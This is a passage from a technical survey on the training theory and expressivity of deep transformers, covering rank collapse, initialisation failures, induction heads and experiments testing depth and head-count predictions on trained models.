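One approach is to train the layers one after another, so that each layer's input is fixed by the time the layer trains. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, do this for a deep convolutional network, not a transformer. Their data come from a grammar that expands a label into several symbols, each of those into several more, and so on for $L$ levels. They give three conditions under which layer-by-layer training works:

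- The label has to be correlated with the low-level parts of the input, so that the first layer can learn something before the others have learned anything.
- The signal from the label must not lead a lower layer to overfit patterns that belong to higher levels.
- Fitting that signal has to produce features that the next layer can use.

This approach assumes away any correction from above, because later layers never repair an earlier layer's mistakes.

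A second approach orders the data from easy to hard, which requires labelled examples of the intermediate steps. A third restricts the weight matrices, for instance by fixing the value matrices so that each layer writes into the right slots. Training then determines only where each head attends. A result on composed functions, described below, uses both approaches.

The fourth approach takes depth to infinity. If each layer changes the token vectors by a vanishingly small amount, depth becomes a continuous variable and the vectors follow a differential equation. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in this limit, gradient descent with vanishingly small steps reaches a global minimum if the initial loss is small enough and the token distributions are different enough from one another. The model allows infinitely many heads, has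 no feed-forward blocks and fixes the key matrix to the identity. The condition on the initial loss is the most restrictive, because it assumes that training starts near a solution, and much of training consists of getting near one.

### Rank collapse

A theorem about many layers can also mislead if the layers lack important parts. Consider two tokens with the one-number vectors 0.5 and −0.5, and a head whose query, key and value weights are all 1. The scores are 0.25 for a token with itself and −0.25 for the other, so the attention weights are

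$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.62 & 0.38 \\ 0.38 & 0.62 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without a residual connection, the new vectors are 0.122 and −0.122. If every layer applied this matrix, the vectors would shrink by a factor of about four per layer. But a real layer recomputes its attention weights. Tokens that are more alike get more nearly equal scores, so the weights become more uniform and the next layer makes the tokens even more alike. The table shows the first token's vector across layers, and the second token's vector is always its negative.

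| Layers applied | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same matrix in every layer | 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.030 | 0.0073 |
| Attention recomputed | 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.0018 | 0.000000006 |
| Recomputed, with residual connections | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.852 | 1.38 |

In the second row, each layer roughly cubes the number. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, prove that this happens in general. Let $r$ be the distance of the input from the nearest set of identical tokens, in a suitable norm. After $L$ layers of pure attention with $H$ heads each, the distance is at most

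$$\frac{(\sqrt{c}\,r)^{3^L}}{\sqrt{c}}, \qquad c = \frac{4BH}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $B$ limits the size of the weights. If $\sqrt{c}\,r$ is below 1, the distance shrinks doubly exponentially with depth. In the limit all the token vectors are the same, so the matrix of vectors has rank one, which gives rank collapse its name. Extra heads do not prevent it. The output is a sum over paths that pick one head in each layer, and every one of these paths collapses.

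The theorem is correct about the reduced model, but it does not imply that deep transformers are useless, because residual connections let some paths skip layers. A path that skips every layer carries the input through unchanged. The proof for models with residual connections shows only that infinitely many weight settings avoid collapse, not that every setting does.

When Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas removed the residual connections from the language models BERT, Albert and XLNet, the token vectors quickly became alike, with or without the feed-forward blocks. In theory, feed-forward blocks slow this collapse if they magnify small differences between the vectors. As the paper acknowledges, the experiment is a poor test of that, because the blocks had been trained with residual connections, so removing those gave them unfamiliar inputs.

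The paper also concludes that transformers behave like ensembles of shallow networks. In small trained models, paths through a single head predicted much better than chance, while long paths barely beat chance. But every path uses attention patterns computed by the whole network. For example, a short path through a second-layer induction head still depends on the first layer, which helps determine the head's attention pattern. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much depth the model needs.

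Rank collapse also affects training. In *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient descent converges for one layer with one head and a feed-forward block, from suitable starting weights. The guaranteed convergence speed depends on how far the vectors after attention are from losing rank. The residual connection keeps the rank up, and without it the guaranteed speed can fall to zero.

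### Two failures at initialisation

Residual connections also have to be strong enough. In *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) calculate how random starting weights affect the tokens in a deep bidirectional transformer, for very wide vectors and very long inputs. If there are $T$ tokens and the attention scores have standard deviation $\beta\sqrt{\ln T}$, the behaviour for unrelated tokens of standard length changes at $\beta = \sqrt{2}$, or a standard deviation of about 3.7 for 1,024 tokens.

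Below that value, attention is nearly uniform and every position receives almost the same average, which is called rank collapse. Above it, each position attends mostly to a few tokens determined by the random weights. At $\beta = 2\sqrt{2}$, for example, a position's squared attention weights add up to 1/2, as they would if it split its attention equally between two tokens. This concentration, called entropy collapse, makes training unstable.

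Residual connections can fix the first failure but not the second, so the initial query and key weights have to be small. The sharp threshold holds only for infinitely long inputs. Real inputs begin to deviate from it at about half the critical value, so $\beta \approx 0.7$ is a safer limit. Query and key weights with variance $1/d$ give scores with a standard deviation of about 1, or $\beta \approx 0.38$ at 1,024 tokens, which is well below that limit.

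Deeper transformers need stronger residual connections to keep their tokens from becoming too similar. Let $\rho$ be the average cosine similarity between tokens, and let $\alpha$ be the factor that multiplies a layer's input before the layer adds the attention output. With small query and key weights, value weights of variance $1/d$ and no feed-forward blocks, the update rule of Giorlandino and Goldt implies that each layer multiplies $\rho/(1-\rho)$ by $1 + 1/\alpha^2$. If $\alpha = 1$, a similarity of 0.01 grows to 0.98 in 12 layers. If $\alpha = 10$, it reaches only about 0.02 after 60 layers. To keep the total growth the same as layers are added, $\alpha$ has to increase roughly as the square root of the depth.

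Feed-forward blocks with random weights and ReLU activations worsen the collapse at this stage by making vectors more similar. Without its residual connection or biases, such a block gives two unrelated vectors a similarity of about 0.32. Applying layer normalisation before attention instead of after it delays the collapse considerably.

Giorlandino and Goldt tested the theory on 60-layer BERT models. Those that started in either collapse region failed to train, as predicted. But the theory describes only the starting point. With small weights and long inputs, it even predicts that the first gradients for the query and key weights vanish. Training still works because the first update reaches the embeddings through the residual connections and breaks the random arrangement that the calculation assumes.

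In causally masked models, the first token attends only to itself, so attention cannot make it more like the others. If the second token splits its attention equally between the first token and itself, each layer halves the distance between them, which shrinks it far more slowly than cubing would. Giorlandino and Goldt expect collapse mainly among later tokens, which attend to nearly the whole input.

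### Induction or memory

Deep models that start well can still learn different mechanisms from similar data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ fixed Markov chains with ten states. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. A model can estimate these probabilities by induction, counting which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the current one. In the string a b a c a b a, the token a has been followed twice by b and once by c, so the counts give b a probability of 2/3. A model can also memorise all $K$ chains, work out which one produced the sequence, and recall that chain's probabilities.

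All the models first learned to predict from token frequencies. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then memorised, while with more they abruptly switched to induction. Between about 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, they would eventually switch from induction to memorisation. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation from how long that second switch took.

The memory mechanism depends on feed-forward blocks, so an analysis of attention-only models would miss it. The first layer gives each pair of neighbouring tokens a code, the second layer averages the codes, and a feed-forward block uses the average to choose the right chain. The codes have to be nonlinear functions of the pairs, because an average of linear codes contains only the frequencies of single tokens. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the average with one from a different chain, the model predicted according to that chain.

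To explain the abrupt start of induction, they reduced the network to eight weights plus preferences for relative positions, and assumed unlimited chains. Two of these quantities, the $a$ and $b$ defined above, control the transition. The product term cannot explain why training moves toward positive values, since negative $a$ and $b$ reduce the loss just as much. Two tiny slopes settle the direction:

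- In a random chain, the next token is slightly more likely than usual to repeat the token before the current one, so attending to the previous position helps a little by itself.
- Even when the first layer averages everything, the current token is slightly over-represented at positions that hold a likely successor, which gives $b$ a small push.

For sequences of 1,024 tokens, the first slope is only about 0.00003, so the weights grow slowly until the softmax makes the loss drop suddenly. Gibson and colleagues removed the first slope by resampling the second-to-last token. As the theory predicts, $a$ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The predicted delay, proportional to $N/\log N$ for sequences of length $N$, also held in a two-layer transformer without its first feed-forward block. That model was trained by gradient descent with momentum, which adds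 part of the previous update to each new one. The prediction did not hold with more elaborate optimisers and positional encodings.

With about 94 chains, some random initializations led to induction and others never did. Slowing the training of the induction heads roughly doubled the threshold number of chains, and telling the network which chain it was reading raised it about tenfold. The outcome therefore depends partly on which mechanism forms first, which a theorem about what two layers can represent cannot predict.

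### Choosing a rule takes three layers

Some tasks require a model to choose a rule before applying it. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) generate sequences in which each token depends on the one $k$ places back. The lag $k$ stays the same within a sequence but varies between sequences, so the model has to infer it.

Suppose the lag $k$ is 1 or 2 and each token repeats the one $k$ places back with probability 0.9. In the string a b a b a b, each token from the third onward differs from the one before it and matches the one two places back, so the evidence at each of these positions is 0.1 for lag 1 and 0.9 for lag 2.

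Their construction uses three attention-only layers. The first computes this evidence at every position, the second averages it over the sequence, and the third uses the averages as attention scores. In this example, the third layer attends to position 5 and copies a as the prediction for position 7. When the lags are consecutive numbers, the construction needs one second-layer head per lag to use all the evidence. With only one second-layer head, it still works but uses only a fraction of the past.

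Trained three-layer models matched the best possible predictions on long enough sequences, and their attention patterns resembled the construction. Models with fewer heads than lags still did well, and one-head models beat the one-head construction by combining evidence in a way that D'Angelo and colleagues could not interpret. They also tried two-layer models with one or three heads in each layer, and all of these failed. Using more than three layers brought no further gain.

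The failure of two layers was observed in experiments, not proved. Two layers can match the last three tokens instead of only the last one, which would solve the task for lags up to 3 if the sequences were very long. But five symbols give 125 possible three-token contexts, and the training sequences had only 128 tokens. The third layer may therefore be needed only to make good use of short sequences. The proof that the construction finds the right lag covers only special cases, such as two lags. D'Angelo and colleagues checked the general claim numerically.

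### Learning composed functions from easy to hard

The strongest training theorem for deep transformers concerns a longer chain of steps. Suppose a prompt says that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then asks which day John plays. The model has to supply from its weights the fact that quarterbacks play football. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies chains that alternate $k$ such hidden facts with $k$ facts from the prompt, where each fact is a permutation of $N$ items. A transformer with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers can represent the whole chain by using the doubling method from an earlier section.

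Wang and colleagues prove that a learner that relies on averages over the data, as gradient descent roughly does, needs a number of examples or steps that grows exponentially with $k$ to learn the task from complete chains alone. This is because a partly correct solution does hardly better than a guess. If one hidden rearrangement is wrong, the later steps scramble the result.

The difficulty disappears if the data also include shorter chains. The model trains on chains of one step in the first stage, two in the second, four in the third, and so on. One large gradient step per stage teaches each layer to join two results from the layer below. The number of examples in the theorem grows like $k^4N^6$, up to logarithmic factors, which is not exponential in $k$ but is still about a billion for $k=16$ steps and $N=5$ items.

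Even without separate training stages, the layers learn in order when the data mix all the chain lengths, because a layer gets no useful gradient while the layer below it attends uniformly. The same zero gradient delays induction here.

The proof uses one head per layer, no feed-forward blocks, no causal mask, fixed value matrices and a separate output matrix for each chain length. Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer encoder, with feed-forward blocks and layer normalisation, to solve four-step chains. It learned from 100,000 examples that mixed one-, two- and four-step chains, but failed when trained only on four-step chains. This is evidence that the claim about data also holds outside the restricted model.

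### Claims without a proof

Ren and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that guarantees for training more than three layers are rare outside infinite-width limits and models that stay near their starting weights, and that they often need heavily modified training methods. For a transformer of ordinary width with four or more layers, softmax attention and feed-forward blocks, whose weights all train together from a standard random start, the following claims have no proof:

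- Gradient descent reaches a low loss on some task that needs the depth.
- Training produces induction heads, selective or otherwise.
- The weights approach a maximum-margin solution, or any other solution that a theorem can identify in advance.
- Several heads in a layer divide the work between them, or a layer with too few heads passes the rest to later layers.

Experiments support the second claim in many models. The third claim is the riskiest to extend from one layer to several. The maximum-margin theorems assume that the token vectors are fixed throughout training or stop changing before the query trains, but in a deep model the lower layers keep changing them.

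## Testing a prediction on trained transformers

Theorems about training do not yet cover full transformers, so we need experiments to find out whether a result about a reduced model also holds for full ones. These experiments can show whether something the theorem leaves out, such as a feed-forward block or a second layer, changes the outcome, but they cannot refute the theorem.

### The task and the score

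The test needs a task with a size parameter $n$, such as the number of bits, because a large enough model can memorise the answers for any single size. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so a table of 256 answers is enough to compute parity or any other function of eight bits. A more informative check is whether a model of fixed size still solves the task as $n$ grows.

Raw accuracy can mislead because guessing is easier at some sizes than at others. Altabaa and colleagues correct for this with the normalised accuracy $(a-b)/(1-b)$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $b$ is the accuracy of the best constant answer. In three-hop induction on eight tokens, a hop often finds no earlier match, which makes the correct answer "none". A model that always answers "none" is right 68% of the time, but its normalised accuracy is zero. From 32 tokens on, the best constant answer is right only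 about a quarter of the time.

### What to vary

The safest starting point is to train the model the theorem assumes. If the result matches the theorem's prediction, the experimenter can remove the simplifications one at a time.

Testing whether the number of heads matters takes two sweeps, because most transformers divide their width among the heads. The first sweep fixes the total key length at, say, 120, so a single head has 120 dimensions and six heads have 20 each. The second gives every head 20 dimensions, so the total grows with the number of heads. If accuracy improves in both sweeps, the number of heads probably matters. If it improves only in the second, the extra width may be responsible. If it falls in the first sweep as the number of heads grows, the heads have probably become too narrow. Adler separated the effect of the number of heads from that of total key length in this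 way, with three runs per setting.

A depth sweep has a similar problem, since each new layer also adds heads and another feed-forward block. A fair comparison includes shallower, wider models with the same number of parameters. Yang and colleagues got a clear result from their sweep of one to ten layers because their theorem predicts exactly how many layers each language needs.

To test a result about fixed QK weights, the experimenter can train one model with the QK weights frozen at random values, one with everything trained, and one that unfreezes the QK weights halfway through. If the third model improves sharply after the change, the frozen weights were limiting its performance. Dong and colleagues also froze the feed-forward blocks instead, which is relevant to theorems about attention-only models. Those models still reached 99.89% on $k$-hop induction and 100% on retrieval, but they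 memorised only 1.13 bits per trained parameter, compared with 2.98 for the standard model. Leaving the feed-forward blocks untrained therefore seems to harm recall of stored facts much more than lookups in the prompt.

The outcome can also depend on the positional encoding. When Altabaa and colleagues trained models on short inputs and tested them on long ones, sinusoidal encodings worked for looking up an item by its index. Encodings based on the distance between two positions worked for one-hop induction, and only models with no positional encoding succeeded on brackets with unlimited nesting. A failure with one encoding is therefore weak evidence about the architecture.

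Even the random seed can affect which algorithm a transformer learns. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to sort 16 different integers. All the models reached 100% accuracy. After the second attention layer was removed from the trained models, some still sorted perfectly, while the rest got nearly every list wrong. Only the models that needed both layers could sort much longer lists.

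Even at short lengths, the models that used one attention layer failed on shuffled runs of consecutive integers, such as 7, 5, 8, 6. These runs are rare in a random list of 16, but longer lists drawn from the same range contain more closely spaced numbers. The pattern reversed for finding the minimum of a list, where models that used one attention layer generalised better. Gatmiry and colleagues used one head per layer to make the mechanisms easier to analyse, so these results also come from a reduced model.

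### Reading the pattern of failures

A single accuracy figure isn't enough to tell why a model failed, so the experimenter needs to measure accuracy separately on the training data, on new inputs of the same length, and on longer inputs.

| Training data | New inputs, same length | Longer inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | fails | no weights compute the function, or training does not find them |
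| succeeds | fails | fails | the model memorised its examples |
| succeeds | succeeds | fails | the solution works only near the training length |
| succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | the model can represent and learn the function, at least at these lengths |

This works only if the training set is too large to memorise, since a model can fit a few hundred examples of almost anything. The first row leaves the main question open. If a construction is known for the architecture, the experimenter can initialise the weights to it and continue training. If the model stays correct, the architecture can represent the function, and the difficulty is in finding the weights. Longer runs and more seeds can also help settle the question.

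Easier supervision is another option. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers failed to learn to tell whether a list of arcs contains a particular arc when the only label was the final answer. They then put the question before the list and labelled every arc as a match or not. Models trained this way solved the task at every size except 128 nodes, where the best seed reached 87%. The researchers attribute the original failure to learning, which is plausible, but the new version changed the order of the input as well as the labels. A causally masked model can compare each arc with the question while reading the list only if the question comes first.

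### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories general enough to classify a wide range of tasks as easy or hard. Earlier sections covered six of them: star-free languages, AC0, TC0, C-RASP, Massively Parallel Computation and average sensitivity. The seventh, bounded attention prefix oracles (BAPO), classifies a task as easy if, wherever the input is split, processing the later part requires only a fixed-size summary of the earlier part and a fixed number of tokens selected from it. No theorem connects BAPO to transformers.

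The 19 tasks include majority and parity, lookups by index, functions of a few hidden positions, binary addition, balanced brackets, induction with one to three hops, and questions about graphs. The sensitivity theory applies to nine of them because it covers only functions of uniformly random bits.

There were three experiments:

- In distribution, a causal model with 4 layers, 4 heads and width 256 trained on one input size at a time, from 8 to 256, and faced new inputs of that size. It used rotary positional encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Each size had five training sets, from 256 to 65,536 examples, and five seeds. A task counted as easy if any of these 25 runs reached 90% normalised accuracy at size 256.
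- For length generalization, models trained on sizes 8 to 32 and faced sizes up to 256. The search covered three model sizes, nine positional encodings and five seeds. A task counted as easy if one trained model stayed above 90% at every size.
- Five pretrained language models answered the same questions in text, with reasoning turned off.

The table shows how often each theory matched the outcome. The last row is a baseline that calls every task hard.

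| Theory | In distribution | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Massively Parallel Computation | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
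| Every task is hard | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

In distribution, 34 of the 40 predictions that a task is hard were correct, compared with 47 of the 83 predictions that a task is easy. One reason is that any cause of failure makes a prediction of difficulty correct, while a prediction of ease is correct only if suitable weights exist and training finds them. For TC0, "easy" means only that the theory does not rule the task out.

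But much of the gap comes from how many of the tasks were hard. All the theories that apply agreed on seven tasks, five easy and two hard, and were right about all of them. The models failed at nine of the 12 disputed tasks. On those 12, predictions of difficulty were correct in 22 of 28 cases (79%) and predictions of ease in 14 of 50 (28%). Neither figure is much better than chance, which would give 75% and 25%. C-RASP's 16 out of 19 also equals the score of a simple rule that calls a task easy only when every theory does. The explanations of individual results are therefore more useful than the totals.

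### Majority, parity and one-hop induction

Majority was easy in both experiments with small models. The limits based on star-free languages and AC0 don't hold here because they assume hard attention, which cannot average. BAPO also fails to predict this result, but for a different reason. Deciding majority requires passing a running count from the earlier part of the string to the later part, and the size of that count grows like $\log n$, so no fixed-size summary is enough. At 256 bits, though, the count takes only about eight bits, which fit easily in a vector of 256 numbers. BAPO's limit may be real for very long inputs, but the experiment could not have detected it.

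The models failed to learn parity on 8-bit strings, even on their training data. Predictions that parity would be easy, based on TC0, Massively Parallel Computation and BAPO, were wrong because they assumed that training finds what some model can compute. Predictions based on star-free languages, AC0 and C-RASP were right that parity would be hard, but their explanation does not apply here because it rules out only a single fixed solution for all lengths. At eight bits, one head with equal attention weights and eight hidden units are enough, and this model had 1,024 hidden units in every layer. The sensitivity theory comes closest because it concerns training, although its theorem cannot explain failures on such short strings. Each run also had only 2,048 optimiser steps, and transformers in other studies have learned longer parities.

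One-hop induction was easy, and C-RASP was the only theory to call it hard. Altabaa and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program solves it at every length. They start from strings of a, b and a filler symbol e, and ask whether two b's ever occur with only fillers between them. Huang and colleagues had shown that no C-RASP program can answer this. Now write q before every a and b, and double every e, so that a b e b becomes

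$$q\;\;a\;\;q\;\;b\;\;e\;\;e\;\;q\;\;b$$

At the last q, the induction answer is b, the token after the previous q. This shows that the last letter before the final b, ignoring fillers, is also a b. A C-RASP program for induction could therefore find the pair, which no C-RASP program can do.

Altabaa and colleagues trace C-RASP's wrong prediction to uniform attention, which cannot select tokens by content, but that is probably only part of the explanation. With four symbols there are only four possible queries, so a program could keep separate counts for each. But counting cannot identify the latest match. C-RASP also matches fixed-precision masked transformers without positional encodings, even if their QK weights are trained, so the impossibility result covers those models too. The small models that succeeded on long inputs used encodings based on distance, which let a head favour recent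 positions. Five of the 27 combinations of model size and encoding worked. The missing positional information is therefore at least as likely a cause as uniform attention.

C-RASP is also credited with predicting that two-hop and three-hop induction are hard. The small models solved two hops only on eight tokens and never solved three hops. But the doubling construction needs three layers for either task, and these models had four. Dong and colleagues' five-layer models, with training settings tuned to the task, were almost perfect on up to 16 hops. The failures in the seven-theory study are therefore more likely to come from its training setup than from any limit that C-RASP describes.

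### Pretrained models against small ones

The five pretrained models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt defined the task, gave three solved examples of size 12 and then asked a question with an input of size 8 to 128. Altabaa and colleagues turned reasoning off because the theories describe a single forward pass. A task counted as easy if at least one model reached 90% at size 128.

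The pretrained models passed only two tasks: checking whether all (or any) of the bits are 1, and checking whether a graph contains a given arc. Small transformers learned the first task but failed the second under ordinary supervision. They also learned majority and lookup by index, which the pretrained models failed as inputs grew.

The two kinds of model faced slightly different problems. In the lookup task, the small model received a separate token for every address and could learn which position it meant, while the language model had to read a number such as "8" and count to that position. Pretraining may have taught the language models to find a repeated phrase in text, which resembles finding an arc in a list. The small models also trained on each task, while the language models saw only three examples. These differences could explain the reversal without any difference in what the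 architectures can represent.

With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 solved most of the settings up to size 128, except for brackets, binary addition and one lookup task. Its failures without reasoning are therefore weak evidence of what the same model can do when it writes intermediate steps. The newest of the five models dates from March 2026, so the results may not apply to later ones.

### Weaknesses of the design

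A single successful run was enough for a pass. Parity of a few hidden bits counted as easy even though almost every run on longer inputs failed. Balanced brackets with unlimited nesting passed the length test because one of five seeds succeeded in one of 27 configurations. If each run has a 5% chance of success, there is a 72% chance that at least one of 25 runs succeeds. This rule is suitable for testing whether training can ever find a solution, but not for testing what it usually finds.

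The in-distribution experiment used one architecture and graded it at one input size, so a "hard" grade could come from the four layers, the rotary encodings or the short training. For example, the models solved the AND or OR of two or three looked-up bits only up to input sizes between 16 and 64. Altabaa and colleagues think more data would help, but the task still counted as hard.

The study leaves out theorems about particular tasks, including the limits on depth that Chen and colleagues proved. It doesn't test the exact head counts either, and its 90% criterion would be too lenient for them. A one-layer attention-only model needs six heads to compute six-bit parity. A four-head model can get 62 of the 64 strings right, missing only 000000 and 111111, because with those two answers flipped, the function changes value only four times as the number of ones grows. Its normalised accuracy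 would be 94%, enough to pass. By the same reasoning, a model with fewer than 20 heads could pass at 100 bits, where the theorem requires 100 heads.

### An experiment on head counts

A better test would start from the model that Rajaraman and colleagues analyse, which has one attention layer, no feed-forward block and a fixed query token at the end. The training set would contain all 64 six-bit strings, so generalisation would play no part. The counting rule in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* gives six functions with different requirements.

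| The answer is 1 when the number of ones is | Heads required |
|---|---|
| at least 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2, 3 or 6 | 3 |
| 0, 3 or 6 | 4 |
| 1, 3 or 6 | 5 |
| odd | 6 |

The models would have 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 8 heads, with either a total key length of 120 or 20 dimensions per head. With 20 seeds for each setting, this would take 1,680 very small runs. A run would pass only if the model got all 64 strings right, computed in 64-bit arithmetic so that rounding does not hide tiny margins.

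If a model passes the test with fewer heads than the theorem requires, there is a mistake in the setup. With at least the required number, the share of seeds that succeed measures how easily training finds the solution. If every seed fails, the experimenter can initialize the model with the known construction to check that the solution can be represented in the arithmetic the model uses.

The next step is to add a feed-forward block with at least six hidden units. One head can then represent all six functions, so the theorem's thresholds should disappear if training finds such weights. If accuracy still depends on the number of heads, the cause must be training. Repeating the sweep with frozen QK weights would show how many random heads are needed to replace trained ones, and repeating it with a second layer would show whether depth can compensate for having fewer heads.

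### An experiment on depth

$k$-hop induction is the natural task for testing depth. The doubling construction gives definite thresholds, such as three layers for three hops and four for seven. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, trained models improved sharply at about the predicted depth. A fuller test would train models with one to six layers on 100-token strings and evaluate them on strings of 100 and 200 tokens. It would use one or four heads per layer at the same total width, three positional encodings and ten seeds, for 1,440 runs in all. The training data should mix shorter chains with chains of the target length, since Wang and colleagues found that models trained only on complete chains fail to learn them.

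If models with too few layers fail on their training data while deeper ones succeed, across seeds and encodings, the depth threshold applies to trained models. If the one-head and four-head models have the same threshold, extra heads do not replace layers on this task. If three-layer models regularly solve seven hops on strings of both lengths, they have found a way to follow a chain in fewer layers than doubling needs. The known lower bound does not rule this out.
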